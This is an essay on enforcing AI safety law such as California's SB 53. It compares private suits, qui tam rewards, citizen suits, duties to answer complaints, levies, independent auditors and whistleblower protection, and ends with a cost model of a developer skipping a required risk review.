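One enforcer can apply a law consistently. If any Californian could sue under SB 53, several judges might interpret the same sentence of OpenAI's framework differently, and the company would not know which safeguards it needed. An official can choose a strong first case, bring similar cases against similar companies, and explain in advance what the office expects.

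AI cases also require technical expertise, and some require dangerous evidence. For example, a plaintiff may have to show that a company underestimated a model's ability to help make a weapon. A public agency can examine that evidence confidentially, but private lawyers might share it with experts, staff and opponents, and each copy would increase the chance of a leak.

Meritless suits are another serious concern, because almost anyone could claim that advanced AI exposes them to some risk. Competitors could sue to delay a product, and lawyers could sue to collect a fee. Companies that publish detailed safety plans might also face more suits, because their plans would contain more promises to sue over.

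Consistency is a better argument for having one authoritative court than for having one plaintiff. Many shareholders sue in Delaware, but its specialist judges still keep company law there fairly consistent. American AI law is not uniform in any case, since three states have passed acts with different deadlines and duties.

A second enforcer can provide a backup, as the IRS did in the Bishop Estate case. Similarly, New York might pursue an AI developer that California left alone. But each state's officials can wait for another state to pay for the case, because if California makes a developer improve its safeguards, New Yorkers are also safer, at no cost to New York.

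The Commission has a stronger claim to expertise than a state attorney general because it has a specialist office and a scientific panel, while an attorney general must hire most of the experts for a case. But expertise affects an enforcer's ability to act more than its willingness. Its engineers may know exactly what is wrong with a model, and their superiors may still decide that a case would cause too much trouble.

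The concern about speculative suits is the best reason not to let everyone claim damages, but it is a much weaker reason to leave a complaint unanswered. The Midas Project sought no money for itself and based its accusation on public documents. It wanted to know whether a company could reinterpret its safety plan after releasing a model, and SB 53 does not require the attorney general to answer that question.

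## Designing an AI oversight body that will act

California's attorney general could leave The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex unanswered without consequences for his office. A legislature that wants a different result can change the terms of the enforcement inequality. A reward raises the enforcer's share *s*, a reserved budget lowers its cost *c*, and a duty to explain inaction publicly raises *V*. Other fields of law have tried most of these measures, so their drawbacks are also known.

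### Paying whoever catches the offender

The boldest remedy for lack of motive is to let the enforcer keep the fine. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed that private people and firms investigate offences, bring the cases (even criminal ones) and keep the whole fine if they won. If they lost, they would pay the defendant's legal costs. Keeping the whole fine makes *s* equal to one, and the risk of paying costs discourages weak cases.

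Their main worry was bribery. Suppose an inspector on a fixed salary discovers an offence that carries a $1 million fine. The offender would willingly pay $200,000 to have the case dropped, and the inspector, who gets nothing from the fine, would be better off accepting. A private enforcer who expected to collect the $1 million would refuse. The proposal is therefore a remedy for one kind of capture as well as for indifference.

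*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes how England relied on private enforcement for much of its law for centuries. It had no public prosecutors, and those who secured convictions collected bounties or split the fines with the Crown. England gradually abandoned the system in the nineteenth century, and Landes and Posner thought it might have had a good reason to do so.

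A government can deter an offence by catching nearly all offenders and fining them modestly, or by catching a few and fining them heavily. If an offence does $1 million of harm, a guaranteed fine of $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million fine cost the offender the same on average, but catching one offender in ten is much cheaper for the government. If private enforcers can keep the $10 million fines, they compete for them and spend more on catching offenders. If together they catch half the offenders, each offender can expect to pay $5 million for $1 million of harm. People then avoid useful activities that might look like offences, and society spends more on detection than it needs to.

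This argument compares private enforcers with an ideal public one that brings exactly the right number of cases. A state with only one half-time position for overseeing charities falls far short of that ideal, so some extra enforcement might help there. A legislature can also pay the enforcer only part of the fine, which keeps the bounty low without reducing the penalty.

### The False Claims Act

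The federal False Claims Act lets a private person who knows of a fraud against the US government sue on behalf of both themselves and the government. This suit is called a *qui tam* action, and the person who brings it is called a relator. The defendant may have to pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The relator files the suit in secret, and the government has 60 days, which a judge can extend, to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, the relator can continue alone.

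Relators typically receive 15% to 30% of what a successful suit recovers, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. In the year to September 2025 they filed 1,297 suits, up from the previous record of 980. Their suits, some of them filed in earlier years, accounted for $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Cases the government had declined to join produced 43% of that $5.3 billion, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *DOJ False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record-Breaking $6.8 Billion in FY 2025*.

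Some of this money may never be paid. *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*, from the whistleblower support group TAF, notes that the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen, which has appealed. Without that verdict, the relators' suits would have brought in about $3.7 billion.

Many relators are employees, so the reward brings in information as well as effort. But it does not replace public staff. The Justice Department's civil fraud office has more than 150 lawyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026).

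#### Control by the government

The government can also end a relator's case. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She later sued both companies, alleging Pfizer had submitted false data. The government first declined to join the case, but later stepped in and asked the judge to dismiss her fraud claims, which it said were weak, contrary to public health policy and expensive to litigate. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026. Willett (2026) wrote in *United States of America ex rel Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that a relator may bring the suit, but the government keeps the right to seek to end it.

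The government may have been right about Jackson's case, but a captured official could use the same power to stop a good one.

#### The challenge in Zafirov

Some judges doubt that Congress can let private people sue for the government. In *Zafirov*, a Medicare fraud case, a federal trial judge in Florida held that relators, the private people who bring such suits, act as federal officers, so the Constitution's Appointments Clause bars them from suing without an official appointment. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. It held that a relator's role is not a continuing office because it ends with the case, brings at most a single payment and cannot pass to anyone else.

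The ruling left two objections for the trial judge, both based on the Constitution's grant of executive power to the president. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that every federal appeals court to decide whether qui tam suits are constitutional has upheld them, but that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in reviewing the question. A federal AI law that paid relators would face the same uncertainty. A state law would be safer, because these objections concern the federal government's powers.

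#### A share of nothing

The False Claims Act could already apply to an AI developer that lied about its cybersecurity to win a federal contract. But most AI safety duties involve no public money, and a risk that never materialised has caused no loss on which a court could award triple damages.

A share of the penalty would also work badly as a reward. A fifth of California's maximum penalty under SB 53 is $200,000, far too little to cover a lawsuit that costs $2 million. A fifth of the largest penalty the European Commission could impose on Anthropic would be about $400 million, enough to attract the bounty hunters Landes and Posner worried about. A fixed reward plus reasonable legal costs would avoid both problems.

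The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another way to put a price on risk. When an AI system causes minor harm that reveals a much larger danger, courts would award punitive damages that reflect that danger. This would give victims of minor accidents a strong motive to sue, but only after someone had been hurt.

### Sixty days' notice

Environmental law relies on plaintiffs who care about the result. The Clean Water Act's *Citizen suits* section lets people sue a polluter whose violation harms or may harm their interests. They must first give 60 days' notice to the polluter, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If the state or federal government is already "diligently prosecuting" the violation in court, they cannot bring their own suit, though they can join a federal one. The word "diligently" lets a judge check whether the government is pursuing its case seriously,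 a check the Massachusetts judges refused to make in *Ames*.

Any civil penalties go to the US Treasury, so the plaintiff's *s* is zero. But the judge can order the polluter to pay a successful plaintiff's legal costs, which lowers *c*.

From 2001 to 2016, citizens brought 170 Clean Water Act suits against private parties, while state and federal officials took about 10,500 enforcement actions, according to *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top* (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021). Environmental cases of every kind made up only 415 of the 266,080 civil suits in federal courts in 2022 (Rea, 2025). These numbers give little reason to fear that a right to sue must produce a flood of litigation.

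Citizen suits also appear to do little to make up for passive officials. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun found that environmental groups sued mostly in states that already had strong programmes and public support. Adelman and Glicksman (2020), in *Reevaluating Environmental Citizen Suits in Theory and Practice*, likewise found little evidence that the suits compensated for lax administrations. A right to sue helps most where organisations have the money to use it. AI watchdogs would probably show a similar pattern, concentrating on OpenAI and its best-known rivals and leaving obscure developers alone.

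The prospect of legal fees can also influence which cases people bring. The National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026), an article critical of these suits, describes a small group of Californian law firms that find targets in a public database and send them standard notices. An aluminium manufacturer agreed to pay more than $325,000, of which $185,500 went to the plaintiff's lawyers and $100,000 to environmental projects. The breakdown leaves out what the factory spent on reducing its own pollution, though the law's purpose was to reduce pollution. The article also counts more than 150 court-approved settlements since 2010, so either the suits have multiplied since 2016 or the earlier study missed some.

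An AI law that copied this model would have trouble with federal standing rules. Someone who fishes in a polluted river can describe an injury to a judge, but a developer that skips a safety test may not have injured anyone yet.

### Complaints that need an answer

Officials can also have a duty to answer complaints without a duty to sue. If officials have to publish a decision and the reasons for it, doing nothing hurts them politically. The reasons also help outsiders tell whether the office saw no breach, lacked evidence or had no staff to spare.

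Federal election law gives complainants a remedy when the Federal Election Commission (FEC) does not act on a complaint. The complainant can ask a judge to declare the delay unlawful. If the judge does so, the commission has 30 days to comply. If it does not, the complainant can sue the alleged offender directly.

This has been slow in practice. In 2018 the Campaign Legal Center complained that a group called 45Committee had failed to register as a political committee. Srinivasan (2024), a federal appeals judge, writes that almost two years passed without visible action, and the centre went to court. According to the FEC, a judge ruled for the centre in November 2021 and later, after the 30 days had passed, allowed it to sue. 45Committee argued that the commission had considered the complaint, but the judge found no evidence of this in the documents the group relied on. An AI law could prevent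 that dispute by counting only a published decision as an answer.

It should also treat silence as a refusal once the deadline passes, because a body that is unable to meet can't give reasons, and complainants then need some other way forward. The FEC was down to two members in October 2026, according to CBS News' *The nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the FEC had been unable to hold a meeting on possible violations for 19 months.

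A judge reviewing a refusal would only need to ask whether the official considered the complaint and gave a relevant reason, not whether the official should have sued. Citizens can already sue the EPA for neglecting a duty that leaves it no discretion. A duty to answer complaints could be mandatory in the same way, even if the decision to sue remained discretionary.

The main drawback is the staff time needed to handle complaints, especially now that AI can write a plausible one in seconds. A law could discourage empty complaints by requiring the detail that companies must already provide when they complain about a model under the European Union's AI Act.

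### An enforcer who can step in

If the first official refuses, somebody else needs the power and money to act. In *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations*, Manne proposed that charities or their founders hire independent monitors, who could go to court to enforce the charity's charter and its managers' duties. He preferred this to letting more people sue. He expected competition for business to keep the monitors diligent, without the frivolous suits or political favouritism of the alternatives.

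Directors who hire their own monitor may prefer a lenient one, and monitors would then compete by being lenient. A founder who chooses the monitor before the directors take office has better reasons to want a strict one. Anthropic, for instance, could have named a monitor in its trust agreement, guaranteed its budget, given it the right to sue the trustees, and left any replacement to a court.

A public official can also be given the right to sue. Under the Clean Water Act, a state's governor can sue the EPA, without first waiting 60 days, for failing to enforce the law against pollution that starts in another state and harms people in the governor's own. This gives the power to an official whose voters are harmed by the violation. New York's attorney general could have a similar right when California takes no action against a developer whose models New Yorkers use.

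Peter Molk and Daniel Sokol, two law professors, argue in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Address Nonprofit Governance Failures* (2020) that attorneys general have little reason to oversee nonprofits that operate in many states. They suggest either a federal monitor or sole oversight by the state of incorporation, subject to minimum standards. They expect states to compete for nonprofits by offering reliable oversight. The second option looks less promising for AI companies, because founders and investors choose where to incorporate, and few customers choose a chatbot based on where its maker is incorporated.

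Two enforcers may make conflicting demands. To keep settlements worthwhile, the law could bind the second enforcer to any settlement the first one reaches, unless a judge finds it plainly inadequate.

### Budgets and job security

An enforcer whose funding depends on an annual vote of the legislature can lose that funding when it angers an influential company. A levy on developers would avoid this. If ten large developers equally shared the cost of an office with a $20 million annual budget, each would pay $2 million a year, or about 0.003% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue.

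The law has to reserve the money for oversight. In 1969 Congress taxed private foundations' investment income, partly to pay for the IRS to supervise them, but the revenue went into the government's general funds.

The main danger of a levy is that the regulator comes to see the companies as customers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, lived on fees from the institutions it supervised. Those institutions could switch regulators, so strictness could cost it income. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis of 2008. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory, at a rate set by law, and companies should not be able to choose their regulator.

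Job security protects an enforcer from the kind of retaliation that Margery Bronster apparently suffered in Hawaii. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves a single fifteen-year term and so doesn't need to please anyone to be reappointed. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced AI, and the head of such a body could also serve a single long term. However, job security also protects a lazy official, which makes the duty to answer complaints more important. The law should also let a deputy take over automatically when a post is empty, because an opponent could otherwise disable the office by leaving the post vacant.

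### Auditors the developer does not choose

Even a well-funded office will have fewer engineers than the companies it oversees. Independent auditors can add expertise, but an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to please whoever hires them.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged a different system for a randomly selected group of factories. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random and paid from a central fund, and some of their readings were checked. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement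 came from ending the factories' choice of auditor.

Under California's hospital law, the attorney general picks the experts and the seller pays them. Illinois could likewise pick the auditors of AI developers and have the developers pay them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have instead proposed requiring developers to buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Competition among regulators might produce better methods, but developers could shop for a lenient regulator unless the government checked the results carefully.

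Assigning auditors at random is harder in AI than in pollution control, because few people can evaluate the most advanced models and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. A waiting period before auditors could join companies they had audited would help, but it would also make auditors harder to recruit.

### Evidence inside the company

Most of the evidence about an AI developer's safety work is in its files and its employees' heads. A right to demand documents has limited use if the company can argue for a year about what the demand covers. A law could suspend the company's permission to release new models until it answers, though this would make an unreasonable demand more harmful.

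Incident reports provide information that nobody would have known to request. In American aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish unintentional violations that they report promptly. This makes people more willing to admit mistakes, but the regulator gives up some cases. An AI law could likewise waive penalties for accidental failures that are reported promptly and keep penalties for hiding them. It should also cover near misses inside the company, since SB 53's definitions may have left out the attack on Hugging Face.

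#### Protecting and paying insiders

Employees can contradict a misleading report, but they risk their jobs. Ventavia dismissed Brook Jackson on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. The courts rejected her retaliation claim, holding that she had not adequately alleged that her complaints were protected activity under the False Claims Act or that Ventavia knew of any such activity. The act protects efforts to stop fraud against the government, so a warning about bad safety practice does not automatically qualify. An AI law should therefore protect reports of danger even when the employee cannot name the rule the company has broken.

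Deadlines matter too. The Clean Water Act gives a dismissed employee only 30 days to ask the Secretary of Labor for help.

SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers but does not reward them. Senator Chuck Grassley, who led the 1986 effort to strengthen the False Claims Act, introduced a federal bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Informants don't have to sue, so officials keep control and the constitutional problem in *Zafirov* does not arise, but an informant gets nothing if officials choose not to act. Rewards may also tempt an employee to let a problem grow before reporting it, so an AI law could pay more for early warnings.

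#### Starting the clock

A company that conceals a breach for long enough can escape enforcement because the time limit expires. The law could instead start the time limit only when the company discloses the relevant facts to the enforcer. Companies would then have a reason to disclose early, because the time limit would not start until they did. California's agreement with OpenAI already includes a small version of this rule: a notice that omits material facts does not start the 21-day waiting period.

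Companies could fairly complain about having to defend decisions made by people who left long ago. A final time limit of perhaps ten years, with an exception for deliberate concealment, would reduce that problem.

### A skipped review under two regimes

Suppose a law requires a risk review before any new model is released, and a developer skips it. The review would have cost $5 million, including the delay, and would have cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. That reduction is worth $50 million on average, so the public loses $45 million when the developer skips the review. Nobody has been hurt. An employee gives the evidence to a watchdog, which complains to the attorney general.

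A lawsuit would cost each side $2 million and have an 80% chance of success. If the developer lost, it would have to carry out the review and pay a $1 million penalty to the state.

Under regime (a), only the attorney general may sue. With no victim and little publicity, winning might be worth $300,000 to the office in reputation and satisfaction, while suing would cost it $2 million. The office will probably do nothing, but an unusually determined official might sue, so the chance of a suit is perhaps 5%. If sued for refusing to do the review, the developer would expect to lose $6.8 million, which is its own legal bill plus an 80% chance of paying $6 million for the review and the penalty. With a 5% chance of a suit, refusing has an expected cost of $340,000, much less than the $5 million the developer would spend on the review.

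Under regime (b), the attorney general must answer the complaint within 60 days, which costs about $50,000 in staff time. If the attorney general declines or doesn't answer, a second enforcer, funded by a levy to bring such cases, can sue. If it wins, the developer also pays the enforcer's $2 million in costs, so the enforcer expects to bear only $400,000. If there is a 90% chance that one of the two sues, refusing the review has an expected cost to the developer of 90% of $8.4 million, or about $7.6 million, so it is better off doing the review.

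| | (a) Attorney general only | (b) Answer in 60 days, then a funded second enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Who would act | The attorney general, if anyone | The attorney general, or the second enforcer after 60 days |
| Enforcer's expected cost of suing | $2 million | $2 million for the attorney general, $400,000 for the second enforcer |
| Chance of a suit if the developer refuses | 5% | 90% |
| Developer's expected cost of refusing | $340,000 | $7.6 million |
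| Likely result | No review | A review without a lawsuit |
| Public's expected net gain | $1.6 million | About $45 million |

The chances of a suit are assumptions, and regime (b) depends heavily on them. The developer will do the review only if it thinks the chance of a suit is above about 60%. If the second enforcer had enough money for only half of such cases, refusing would cost the developer $4.2 million on average, so it would refuse. A legislature that created a second enforcer but gave it half the budget it needed could get almost none of the benefit.

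The second enforcer would usually drop a weak complaint because, with a 20% chance of winning, it would expect to bear $1.6 million of its costs. Even if the enforcer were 90% likely to sue, the developer would expect to lose about $3.2 million by refusing, so it would rather fight than spend $5 million.

The office would still have to answer every complaint. At $50,000 each, 200 complaints a year would cost $10 million, so a single case like this one would more than pay for the system.

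### Acting before anyone is hurt

Nobody could actually tell a court that the review would halve a 1% risk. If the enforcer had to prove how dangerous a model was, it might have no case until after an accident. The law can avoid this by making it a breach to skip the review, so the judge only has to decide whether the developer did what the law required. The court would then order the developer to do the review, which requires no estimate of damages. The developer could still respond with a superficial review, so somebody independent would have to judge its quality.

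Sixty days may also be too long, since a developer can release a model to millions of people in an afternoon. The Clean Water Act allows immediate suits over some violations, including breaches of its toxic pollution standards. An AI law could similarly let either enforcer ask a judge to order a short delay when a release is imminent and the developer hasn't finished the required review. Some delays would hold back safe and useful products, so the order should expire as soon as the developer completes the review.

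A competitor would like to cause such a delay in a launch, and Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI showed how much a rival will spend to enforce another organization's duties. Yet rivals are among the few outsiders who know what a proper safety test involves. The law could let them submit evidence while the two public enforcers alone decide whether to sue and control the case. It could also require everyone who complains to say who is paying them.

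Developers could also abuse the system. A group friendly to a developer might file a deliberately weak complaint so that the attorney general would reject it, and the developer could then cite the rejection as proof that it had done nothing wrong. A rejection should therefore not prevent anyone from complaining again with better evidence.
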